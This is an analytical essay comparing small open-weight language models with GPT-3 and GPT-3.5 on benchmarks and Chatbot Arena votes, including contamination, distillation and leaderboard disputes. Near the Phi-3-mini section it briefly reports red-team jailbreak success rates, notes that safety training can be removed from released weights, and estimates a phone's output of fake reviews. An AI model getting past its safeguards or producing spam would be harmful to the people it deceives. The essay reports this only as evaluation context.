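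*BLOOM* (2022) estimates that training BLOOM used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, compared with 324 for OPT-175B and 1,287 for GPT-3. Training a model of GPT-3's size took much less electricity than it had two years earlier, but running one still required an institution's resources. A Meta team wrote in early 2023 that neither OPT nor BLOOM could compete with the best unreleased models, which were smaller, at 62 to 70 billion parameters.

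### LLaMA-13B

That team had built LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) claimed that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. LLaMA-13B is slightly too large to count as small here, but it has about a thirteenth of GPT-3's parameters and ran on a single data-centre chip.

Touvron and colleagues designed LLaMA with running costs in mind. For a fixed training budget, a larger model trained on less text may score best, but it costs the developer more each time someone uses it. The team therefore trained smaller models for much longer than usual, using a trillion tokens for each of the two smallest.

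All the scores below are percentages, from tests in which the models saw no worked examples:

| Test | Task | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | 60.5 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| PIQA | Choose the physically sensible method | 81.0 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likely next event in a scene | 78.9 | 79.2 | 76.1 |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two things a sentence refers to | 70.2 | 73.0 | 70.1 |
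| ARC Easy | School science | 68.8 | 74.8 | 72.8 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 51.4 | 52.7 | 47.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Apply elementary science facts | 57.6 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| RACE, middle school | English reading exam | 58.4 | 61.6 | 61.1 |
| RACE, high school | English reading exam | 45.5 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions from memory | 14.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |

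LLaMA-13B is ahead on eight of the ten tests, so the claim holds as stated, but most of the margins are thin. On the first seven tests, which measure common sense, LLaMA-13B leads by an average of 3.7 points, or 1.4 without BoolQ. GPT-3's BoolQ score is suspiciously low. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that GPT-3 and OPT models both scored about what they would have got on it by always giving the more common answer.

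Touvron and colleagues also took GPT-3's scores from its original paper instead of testing it themselves, so leads of one or two points mean little. It is fair to conclude from the table that a model one-thirteenth the size of GPT-3 roughly matched it on these tasks and clearly beat it on a few.

LLaMA-7B, which does count as small, trailed GPT-3 by less than a point on average across the six common-sense tests other than BoolQ. It was further behind on tests of knowledge. Given 64 worked examples on Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B rose to 26.1% and GPT-3 to 29.9%. On MMLU, LLaMA-7B scored about 35%, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%.

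Meta offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and the files spread from there. Other groups soon built on the model, and one of them made Vicuna-13B. *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Vicuna-13B reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality in a preliminary test. GPT-4 was the judge, and later, more careful comparisons found Vicuna far behind GPT-3.5 in mathematics.

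In July 2023 Meta stopped limiting access to selected researchers and offered its next generation of models, Llama 2, to nearly anyone who accepted the licence. Meta reported an MMLU score of 45.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version, just above GPT-3's, so a small model had now matched GPT-3 on the test where size had seemed to matter most. Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral, soon beat GPT-3 by a much wider margin, scoring 64.2%.

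### A model 350 times smaller

The most extreme case is the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released in September 2024. It has half a billion parameters, a third as many as the largest GPT-2. Its weights take up about one gigabyte, and anyone may use it commercially. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the base model scores 47.5% on MMLU, compared with the 43.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for GPT-3. Alibaba's previous half-billion-parameter model had already scored 44.3%.

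Both systems were tested under similar conditions, as base models given five worked examples for each subject. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so chance accounts for only about half a point either way in each score, and the 3.6-point gap is unlikely to be luck. It could still come from a difference in procedure, because Alibaba ran one test and Hendrycks and colleagues ran the other.

So the half-billion model outscores GPT-3 on MMLU, though perhaps by less than the figures suggest. GPT-3's own score was low, which matters to the comparison. After correcting for guessing, GPT-3 scored about 25% and the Qwen model 30%. GPT-3's results ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26%, about what guessing would earn, on college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. It could recite the order of arithmetic operations but then completed "(1 + 1) × 2 ="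 with 3. Its confidence in its answers was also unreliable, differing from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points in some subjects.

The result looks very different on tests of everyday common sense. The next table sets GPT-3 against four sizes of Qwen2.5, all base models:

| Test | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Qwen2.5 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
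| MMLU | 43.9 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 65.6 | 74.2 |
| ARC Challenge | 51.4 | 35.6 | 54.7 | 56.5 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 71.1 | 75.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 74.6 | 80.2 |

On WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%, the half-billion-parameter model does barely better than chance, and on HellaSwag it is 27 points behind GPT-3. It had the advantage of between 5 and 25 worked examples on the last three tests, whereas GPT-3 had none. Qwen2.5 needs about 1.5 billion parameters to pass GPT-3 on school science, 3 billion on WinoGrande and 7 billion on HellaSwag. GPT-3 would probably have scored higher with examples, so Qwen2.5 may need more parameters than this to match it.

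Alibaba's choice of training data partly explains this. It used 18 trillion tokens, cutting back on shopping sites, social media and entertainment in favour of science, technology and academic writing. It also had a much larger Qwen model write additional training text about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. This data is good preparation for MMLU, whose questions come from exams and textbooks, but is less useful for guessing what a person in an everyday scene will do next.

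Contamination is another possible explanation. MMLU's questions have been public since 2020, long before Alibaba collected its data. To keep test questions out, the Qwen Team compared each training text *s<sub>t</sub>* with each test text *s<sub>e</sub>* and found their longest common subsequence (LCS), meaning the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both, not necessarily side by side. It deleted the training text if

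$$|\mathrm{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \ge 13 \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathrm{LCS}(s_t, s_e)| \ge 0.6 \times \min(|s_t|, |s_e|)$$

where the bars denote length in tokens. For a 40-token question inside a long web page, the page had to share at least 24 of the question's tokens in order. The rule catches copies and light edits, but a translated or thoroughly reworded question could get through. GPT-3 may have had some help of this kind too, because Hendrycks and colleagues collected their questions from free websites that could have been in its training data.

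The small model can still have real abilities if either explanation is correct. It solves 30.5% of the HumanEval programming problems, about three more of the 164 than OpenAI's 12-billion-parameter Codex, which solved 28.8% with one attempt in 2021. The small model also solves 41.6% of GSM8K's school word problems. A tiny model can evidently become quite good at what its developers concentrate on while remaining much worse than GPT-3 at other tasks.

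None of these tests measures GPT-3's ability to write long passages in almost any style after seeing a few examples. That ability first drew attention to the model, and it is also the one most relevant to propaganda and spam. OpenAI shut GPT-3 down eight months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so nobody outside OpenAI can run the two models side by side to compare their writing.

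## Phi-3-mini against GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 was harder to match than GPT-3, because OpenAI had trained it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. When Microsoft released Phi-3-mini on 23 April 2024, it said in the *Phi-3 Technical Report* that the model "rivals" GPT-3.5. Human Progress' *Microsoft Makes a New Push Into Smaller AI Systems* quotes a news story in which the company says that the model performed "almost as well", but Windows Central's headline was *Microsoft's new lightweight AI model is as capable as GPT-3.5*. In its launch post, *Introducing Phi-3*, Microsoft claimed that two larger models, phi-3-small (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-medium (14 billion), outperformed GPT-3.5, but did not claim this for Phi-3-mini.

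### Training data chosen to teach reasoning

Phi-3-mini has an ordinary architecture, similar enough to Llama 2's that developers could reuse software written for that model. Microsoft wrote in an early abstract of the *Phi-3 Technical Report* that the innovation "lies entirely in our dataset for training".

Microsoft trained phi-3-mini on public web pages, filtered by "educational level", and on synthetic text written by larger language models. The first of two training phases used mostly web pages and taught general knowledge and language. The second used a more strictly filtered selection of those pages, plus synthetic text meant to teach logical reasoning and niche skills.

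The filter removed accurate text as well as junk. Microsoft's example is the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day. Microsoft reasoned that a very large model might benefit from learning it, but that such trivia would leave a model with only 3.8 billion parameters less room for reasoning. The right mix of data therefore depends on the model's size. Phi-3-medium was trained on the same data, and on some tests its gain over Phi-3-small was much smaller than Phi-3-small's gain over Phi-3-mini. Microsoft thought the mix might need more work for a model that large.

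*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later Microsoft model, gives an example of why a model might learn better from another model's writing than from a person's. A person who has already solved a mathematics problem may start the written solution with the answer. A model training on that text has to predict the answer before it has seen any reasoning, which is too hard. A language model writes its solutions one token at a time, so each step tends to follow from the text before it.

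Abdin and colleagues also wrote that the earlier Phi models learned largely by imitating GPT-4's output, a method called distillation. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's weights private, but a small model with open weights could still learn from its text. This may have been harder for other developers, because Microsoft was OpenAI's business partner.

Finally, Microsoft tuned the model on example conversations and on pairs of replies, training it to favour the better reply in each pair. The download page for the updated version from June 2024, Microsoft's *Phi 3 mini 4k Instruct*, lists 4.9 trillion training tokens and ten days of training on 512 H100 chips. At about $3 per chip per hour, the rental price Willison gave for nanochat's machine, that training would cost roughly $370,000, excluding failed experiments, salaries and the cost of generating the synthetic text.

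### Microsoft's comparison table

Microsoft compared Phi-3-mini with version 1106 of GPT-3.5, from November 2023. The table below shows the five tests Phi-3-mini won and the five it lost by the most, out of the 20 that Microsoft averaged. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Task | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | Judge people's motives and reactions | 76.6 | 79.2 | 68.3 |
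| GSM8K | School word problems | 82.5 | 89.6 | 78.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed puzzles, many of them logical | 71.7 | 79.1 | 68.3 |
| WinoGrande | Work out which of two things a sentence refers to | 70.8 | 81.5 | 68.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday common sense | 80.2 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| ANLI | Decide whether one statement follows from another | 52.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| MBPP | Write short Python programs | 70.0 | 71.7 | 77.8 |
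| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 53.8 | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| AGIEval | Admission and professional exams | 37.5 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | 64.0 | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Average of all 20 | | 69.7 | 73.6 | 72.8 |

On nine of the other ten tests, GPT-3.5 leads by between 1.7 and 4.0 points. The tenth is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* seems to misprint GPT-3.5's score on this test as 85.8, the same as its TriviaQA score. With that score, GPT-3.5's average would be 73.8, but the report prints 72.8. The download page lists 67.7, which fits the printed average and reduces GPT-3.5's lead on TruthfulQA from 20.8 points to 2.7.

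Some of Phi-3-mini's wins are weak. It leads by only 0.6 points on CommonsenseQA. On WinoGrande, GPT-3.5 scored 68.8%, below the 70.2% reported for the original GPT-3 without worked examples. Either OpenAI's later training made the model slightly worse at this task, or Microsoft's testing procedure understated GPT-3.5's ability.

Microsoft also reported two results that were not part of the average. The models effectively tied on MT-Bench. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Phi-3-mini led by 32.8% to 29.0% when the prompt included two worked examples. Without examples, the original Phi-3-mini scored 23.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 30.8%, according to the download page. Which model led therefore depended on the prompt, and neither did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

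Phi-3-mini can therefore fairly be said to rival GPT-3.5, but not to surpass it. Phi-3-small has a stronger claim to surpassing it. With the TruthfulQA correction, Phi-3-small beats GPT-3.5 on 13 of the 20 tests, ties on one and loses on six, although its average is only 0.8 points higher. It loses on both programming tests, and by more than ten points on competition mathematics.

The same table supports Microsoft's other launch claim, that Phi-3-mini does better than models twice its size. It averages 69.7, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its wider leads over base models are somewhat suspect, because Microsoft's procedure gave the base model Mistral 7B 58.5% on HellaSwag, well below the 76.1% that Meta had reported for the older LLaMA-7B. This problem should affect the comparison with GPT-3.5 less, since both it and Phi-3-mini are instruction-tuned.

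### Reasoning and stored knowledge

TriviaQA alone accounts for about a third of GPT-3.5's total lead over Phi-3-mini. Without it, the gap between the averages shrinks from 3.1 points to 2.2. Microsoft also grouped results from 100 public datasets by subject, using the June 2024 update of Phi-3-mini:

| Category | Phi-3-mini, June 2024 | GPT-3.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 70.8 | 71.8 | 1.0 |
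| Mathematics | 50.6 | 52.8 | 2.2 |
| Popular combined benchmarks | 61.1 | 67.0 | 5.9 |
| Language understanding | 60.5 | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| Robustness | 61.1 | 69.3 | 8.2 |
| Programming | 60.7 | 70.4 | 9.7 |
| Languages other than English | 56.7 | 71.0 | 14.3 |
| Factual knowledge | 38.4 | 63.4 | 25.0 |

GPT-3.5 leads Phi-3-mini in all eight categories, only slightly in reasoning but by a very wide margin in factual knowledge. This is roughly what one would expect, since Phi-3-mini's developers removed trivia from its training data.

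Phi-3-mini's size only partly explains its limited factual knowledge, although Microsoft blamed size, writing that the model "simply does not have the capacity" to store much. Phi-3-small has nearly twice as many parameters but scores lower on TriviaQA, 58.1% against 64.0%. Mistral 7B, which is about the same size as Phi-3-small, scores 75.2%, while Phi-3-medium, which is twice as large, scores 73.9%. A model of 7 billion parameters can evidently hold far more trivia than Phi-3-small does, so the choice of training data must matter a good deal too.

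Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Abdin and colleagues reported that it beat GPT-4o, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, by 56.1% to 50.6% on GPQA and by 80.4% to 74.6% on competition mathematics. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0% and GPT-4o scored 39.4%.

Microsoft's proposed remedy was to connect the model to a search engine. In its demonstration, Phi-3-mini answered a question about the Winter Olympics incorrectly without search results, and correctly and in more detail with them. This probably works well for looking up single facts, but it requires an internet connection, so a user who relies on it gives up offline use, one of the main attractions of having the model on a phone.

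Microsoft acknowledged that it had mostly restricted the model to English. The first release was also bad at producing text in a fixed format for other software to read. It scored 11.5 on Microsoft's internal test of JSON, a common format of this kind, and the June update raised the score to 52.3. Someone building a product on the original model would have noticed this weakness quickly, but none of the 20 tests in the main comparison was designed to measure it.

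### Did the Phi models learn the tests?

Many researchers suspected that language models' scores were inflated because benchmark questions had appeared in their training data. It was reasonable to suspect this of the Phi models, since Microsoft had selected their training text for its educational value and benchmarks consist largely of exam questions.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this with new problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, spent about $180,000 to have people write and check imitations of GSM8K problems without help from any language model. In one problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price per share would earn him $24 in total (the answer is $44). Each writer saw three real GSM8K problems as a guide. A second person then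 solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The final set, GSM1k, contains 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts. The team kept it private so that it would not end up in training data.

A lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K is informative only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Others, given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. The new problems were therefore about as hard as the old ones, and possibly a little easier.

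The team tested each model with two prompts. The standard one contained five worked examples from GSM8K's training set. The alternative used different examples and a slightly different answer format.

| Model | Prompt | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Standard | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Standard | 76.0 | 75.0 | 0.9 |
| Phi-3-mini | Alternative | 80.7 | 80.0 | 0.7 |
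| GPT-3.5 | Alternative | 74.2 | 75.9 | −1.7 |

Phi-3-mini loses its lead on the new problems and ties with GPT-3.5 when given the standard prompt, but with the alternative prompt its score barely drops and it leads by about four points. A second version of Phi-3-mini, which accepts longer texts, drops more with the alternative prompt (3.5 points) than with the standard one (1.1). The four drops average 2.3 points, and chance alone could easily move each by a point or two. Microsoft's figure of 82.5% therefore probably overstates Phi-3-mini's ability slightly, but the model does seem to be at least as good as GPT-3.5 at school arithmetic it has never seen.

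The evidence against the Phi family as a whole is stronger. With the standard prompt, Phi-1.5 scored 5.1 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and Phi-2 scored 6.3 points lower. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nearly every Phi model did better on GSM8K than it should have. The largest drop for any model was 8.0 points. (An online summary of the study gives 13%, a figure they later revised.) Still, Phi-2 could not have solved the new problems by memorising GSM8K, and with 2.7 billion parameters it solved just over half of them, close to the score of a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

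To look for memorisation, the team measured how predictable each model found the text of GSM8K's test problems. For a problem *c* characters long, made up of tokens *x<sub>i</sub>*, they computed

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A higher value suggests that the model may have seen the text before. Models with higher values did tend to show larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Zhang and colleagues therefore thought that leaked test questions were only part of the cause. Developers might also have collected training data that resembled the benchmarks, or chosen which version of a model to release by its benchmark scores.

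The first of these fits what Microsoft has said about its methods. Abdin and colleagues wrote that question-and-answer data had contributed significantly to earlier models' mathematical reasoning and "academic performance". Training a model on exam-style questions isn't dishonest and can teach it real skills, but exam-style benchmarks are then likely to overstate how well the model handles other work.

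Microsoft does not appear to have replied directly to the GSM1k study. Its closest response came in December 2024, when Abdin and colleagues wrote that they had improved the removal of test questions from phi-4's training data "compared to previous Phi models". They also tested phi-4 on the American AMC mathematics competitions of November 2024, held after they had collected all its training data. Phi-4 averaged higher scores than much larger models across 100 attempts at each of four tests. This is good evidence that phi-4's mathematical ability is real, but Microsoft did not report the same check for Phi-3-mini.

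### Running the model on a phone

The 1.8-gigabyte version of Phi-3-mini generates more than 12 tokens a second on an iPhone 14, or roughly 500 English words a minute, which is faster than most people read. Its parameters are rounded to 4 bits, which usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, and Microsoft's report gives no separate scores for this version.

At that speed, one phone could generate ten thousand fake product reviews of 100 tokens each in about 23 hours, provided it didn't overheat. Plausible reviews require little factual knowledge, so Phi-3-mini's greatest weakness against GPT-3.5 would hardly matter.

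Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini to refuse harmful requests and had an internal team attack it repeatedly to find gaps. In the final tests, GPT-4 simulated the user, and attempts to get around the safeguards produced a reply with at least some harmful content about 12% of the time. The rate for Llama 3 8B was 13%. These figures are for models with their safety training intact, and anyone with the weights can remove that training.

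Microsoft released Phi-3-mini under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell it with almost no conditions. In September 2026 its download page still showed about 476,000 downloads in the previous month.

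## Gemma 2 against GPT-3.5 in blind human votes

Three months after Phi-3-mini, Google released Gemma 2 2B, an even smaller model with 2.6 billion parameters, and made a stronger claim for it. In *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*, Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google wrote that it "surpasses all GPT-3.5 models on the Chatbot Arena".

Microsoft had compared Phi-3-mini with GPT-3.5 mainly on exam-style tests. Chatbot Arena instead records which of two answers people prefer. These votes are more relevant to the worry behind withholding GPT-2, because spam and propaganda also depend on how readers react to a text, although people can like an answer without being persuaded by it.

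Gemma 2 2B led gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, by 10 or 13 points, depending on the source. Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists scores of 1,126 and 1,116, while VentureBeat reported 1,130 and 1,117. SiliconANGLE (2024) also gave Gemma 2 2B 1,126 points. The table in Google's report stops at 1,114 and includes no other version of GPT-3.5, presumably because the others scored lower.

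### How votes become a rating

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, and the team filters out conversations that mention the name of a model or its developer. By January 2024, the team had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

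A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a score *R* and assumes that the difference between two scores determines who is likely to win. On the scale the site uses,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A program then finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 of 100 votes. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the scores should differ by 400 × log<sub>10</sub> 1.5, about 70 points. If B also beats a third model, C, in 60 of 100 votes, A's score is about 141 points above C's. The formula then predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C, even if no voter has compared the two.

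Leaving ties aside, with a 10-point lead Gemma 2 2B would win about 51.4% of votes against GPT-3.5. A 13-point lead corresponds to winning 51.9%.

Even this lead is compatible with a tie. Google gave a margin of error of 10 points either way for Gemma 2 2B, which was new to the site. The margin for GPT-3.5 was three or four points, since people had been voting on it for much longer. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, had already counted 15,974 votes for that version by December 2023. If the two errors are independent, the lead is 10 points give or take about 11, which means a win rate for Gemma between just under 50% and 53%.

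The result is still impressive for a model of this size. The two open models that LMSYS named in December 2023 as coming close to GPT-3.5 had 34 and 70 billion parameters.

Google's claim would have had much stronger support if it had been about Gemma 2 9B, which it had released in June 2024. That model has 9.2 billion parameters, so it counts as small here, and it scored 1,187. Its 71-point lead over GPT-3.5 corresponds to winning 60% of votes and is far larger than the margins of error. It was also level with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 1,186.

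### Learning from a larger model's probabilities

Google trained both models by distillation. In ordinary training, a model learns only from the token that actually comes next in the text. For Gemma 2, Google ran a larger model, the teacher, on the same text and trained the smaller one, the student, to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. If *P<sub>T</sub>* is the teacher's probability for token *x* after the context *x<sub>c</sub>*, and *P<sub>S</sub>* is the student's, training minimises

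$$-\sum_{x} P_T(x \mid x_c)\,\log P_S(x \mid x_c)$$

In this example, only three words can follow the phrase "She poured herself a cup of", and the training text continues with "tea". The table shows a teacher, two possible students and each student's penalty under the two methods, calculated with natural logarithms.

| | tea | coffee | soup | Ordinary penalty | Distillation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
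| Teacher | 60% | 35% | 5% | | |
| First student | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Second student | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.69 | 1.27 |

Ordinary training penalises both students equally, by −ln 0.5, because both gave "tea" a probability of 50%. Distillation also scores the other two words. The first student's penalty is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.35 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.85, close to the minimum of 0.82 for an exact copy of the teacher. The second student's penalty is larger because it gave soup a higher probability than coffee. Ordinary training could correct this too, but only after the student had trained on enough sentences about cups of coffee. Gemma 2's real vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the teacher supplies a lot of extra information at every step.

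Google tested how much distillation helps by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, with and without a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with the teacher and 60.3 without it. In another experiment, a distilled model with 400 million parameters reached a perplexity of 17, the same as an ordinary model with a billion. These comparisons slightly favor distillation because they use equal amounts of text but don't count the computing needed to run the teacher.

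Google trained the released 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion. It argued that adding more text had become an inefficient way to improve small models, since the latest ones needed up to 15 trillion tokens to gain a percentage point or two.

This form of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which Google had because the teacher was its own model. Microsoft had trained the Phi models partly on text that larger models wrote. Such text contains less information per token than the probabilities do, but training on it doesn't require access to them. Keeping weights private therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

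After the main training, Google also tuned the Gemma models on example conversations in which the teacher had written most of the replies. It then trained them to produce answers that a separate scoring model rated highly. The scoring model was about ten times as large as the model it rated, and Google designed it with more emphasis on long conversations. This stage probably contributed a lot to the appeal of Gemma's answers to voters.

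### Much lower scores on exams

The next table compares the two Gemma models' scores with Microsoft's figures for GPT-3.5. Gemma's MMLU and MBPP scores are for the instruction-tuned versions, and its other scores are for the base models.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.1 | 72.3 | 71.4 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 36.6 | 59.2 | 77.8 |
| TriviaQA | 60.4 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
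| GSM8K | 24.3 | 68.6 | 78.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 41.9 | 68.2 | 68.3 |
| AGIEval | 31.5 | 52.8 | 48.4 |
| WinoGrande | 71.3 | 80.6 | 68.8 |

Gemma 2 2B trails GPT-3.5 by 15 points on MMLU. Corrected for guessing, Gemma's score is 41% and GPT-3.5's is 62%. Differences in testing can't plausibly explain this gap. When Google tested Gemma 2 2B with 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring method, its MMLU scores had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. Microsoft tested the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whereas the arena comparison used the June version, but that is also unlikely to explain such a large gap.

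The figures for the base models need more caution. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, Google reports 68.6% for the 9B base model, while the *Gemma 2 9B* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists 85%, probably for the tuned version. That would put Gemma 2 9B ahead of GPT-3.5 on this test. Tuning would presumably help the 2B model too, though it starts 54 points behind.

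The 9B model roughly matches GPT-3.5 on exams but is clearly weaker at programming and trivia. The 2B model is far behind GPT-3.5. It also scores 13 points below Phi-3-mini on MMLU, even though Phi-3-mini was itself weak in factual knowledge.

### Why voters might prefer the model that knows less

Arena visitors choose their own questions, and many everyday requests don't need the knowledge that MMLU tests. A model can therefore be far worse at difficult questions and still come out slightly ahead. As an invented example, suppose both models can handle four in five prompts, and voters like Gemma's style enough to choose it 58% of the time on these. On the remaining fifth, which require more knowledge, Gemma wins only 25%. It would then win 0.8 × 58% + 0.2 × 25% = 51.4% of all votes, the rate its actual 10-point lead implies.

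Voters also can't always tell when an answer is wrong. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. An arena visitor who doesn't know the answer may well vote for a fluent wrong one that would be marked wrong on an exam.

A month after Google's announcement, LMSYS tried to measure how much style influenced the votes. *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features of each answer to the rating formula: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. LMSYS then estimated each feature's effect on the votes along with the models' scores. It measured the difference in length as a proportion of the two answers' total length, so 20 extra tokens matter a lot when the other answer has 20 and hardly at all when it has 500.

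Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, the next largest. If one unit of this measure is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of votes. This is a bigger advantage than Gemma 2 2B had over GPT-3.5. Adjusting for all four features moved Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, from 6th place to 18th, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

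LMSYS published adjusted rankings for 20 leading models, but Gemma 2 2B and GPT-3.5 were not among them, so the rankings don't show which of the two would lead after the adjustment. The adjustment could also remove too much. LMSYS pointed out that a longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, and the analysis can't separate this from a simple preference for length. LMSYS's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

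### Training on the questions visitors ask

According to Google's technical report, Gemma 2's tuning data included prompts, but not answers, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations that LMSYS had gathered from the public and released. The dataset contains no votes, so Gemma could not have learned directly from it which answers people preferred. But the prompts let Google train Gemma on the kind of question that arena visitors ask, with replies written mostly by a stronger model.

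An experiment by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) in *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests how much such practice can help. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the training data. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
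|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. One reason may be that visitors repeat prompts. Of the arena prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Arena, the organisation that now runs the site, objected that the experiment doesn't establish a gain on the arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes. That does leave the exact size of the effect uncertain. But Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes, so it would be surprising if none of the gain carried over.

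Google did not report results for a version of Gemma 2 2B trained without LMSYS-Chat-1M, so it is hard to say how much of the model's score came from that dataset. Using it wasn't cheating, since any developer could have done the same. Training on realistic questions may also make a model more useful to people. Google had people hold long conversations with its models in 500 scenarios that it had kept out of training. They rated their satisfaction with Gemma 2 2B at 3.64 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the older Gemma 1.1 7B. So the new model's conversational ability extended beyond the arena, although this test did not include GPT-3.5.

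### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues' best-known complaint was that the arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Because every score includes some luck, the highest of several tends to be too high. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the arena.

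*The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena disagreed about how much developers could raise their scores by testing several unreleased versions of a model. Using simulations, the paper estimates a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that these gains depended on how much variation the researchers had chosen to put into the simulation. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived. Arena also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and allowed any developer to submit several versions. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough people had voted after release.

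The audit of private testing began about five months after Gemma 2 2B came out, and only one of Google's private versions in it appeared to be a Gemma model, from the later Gemma 3 family. The audit therefore provides no evidence that Google selected Gemma 2 2B through private testing. But Gemma's lead was so small that even an effect the size of Arena's lower estimate would erase it.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. Arena is right, and such noise is also a good reason not to give much weight to Gemma's 10-point lead, even though Gemma's margin of error was only half as wide.

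### Google's own assessment of the risk

Google released the weights of all the Gemma 2 models, arguing in its technical report that larger and more powerful open models already existed, so the release would have "a negligible effect on the overall risk landscape". This is an argument about marginal risk, the additional harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do.

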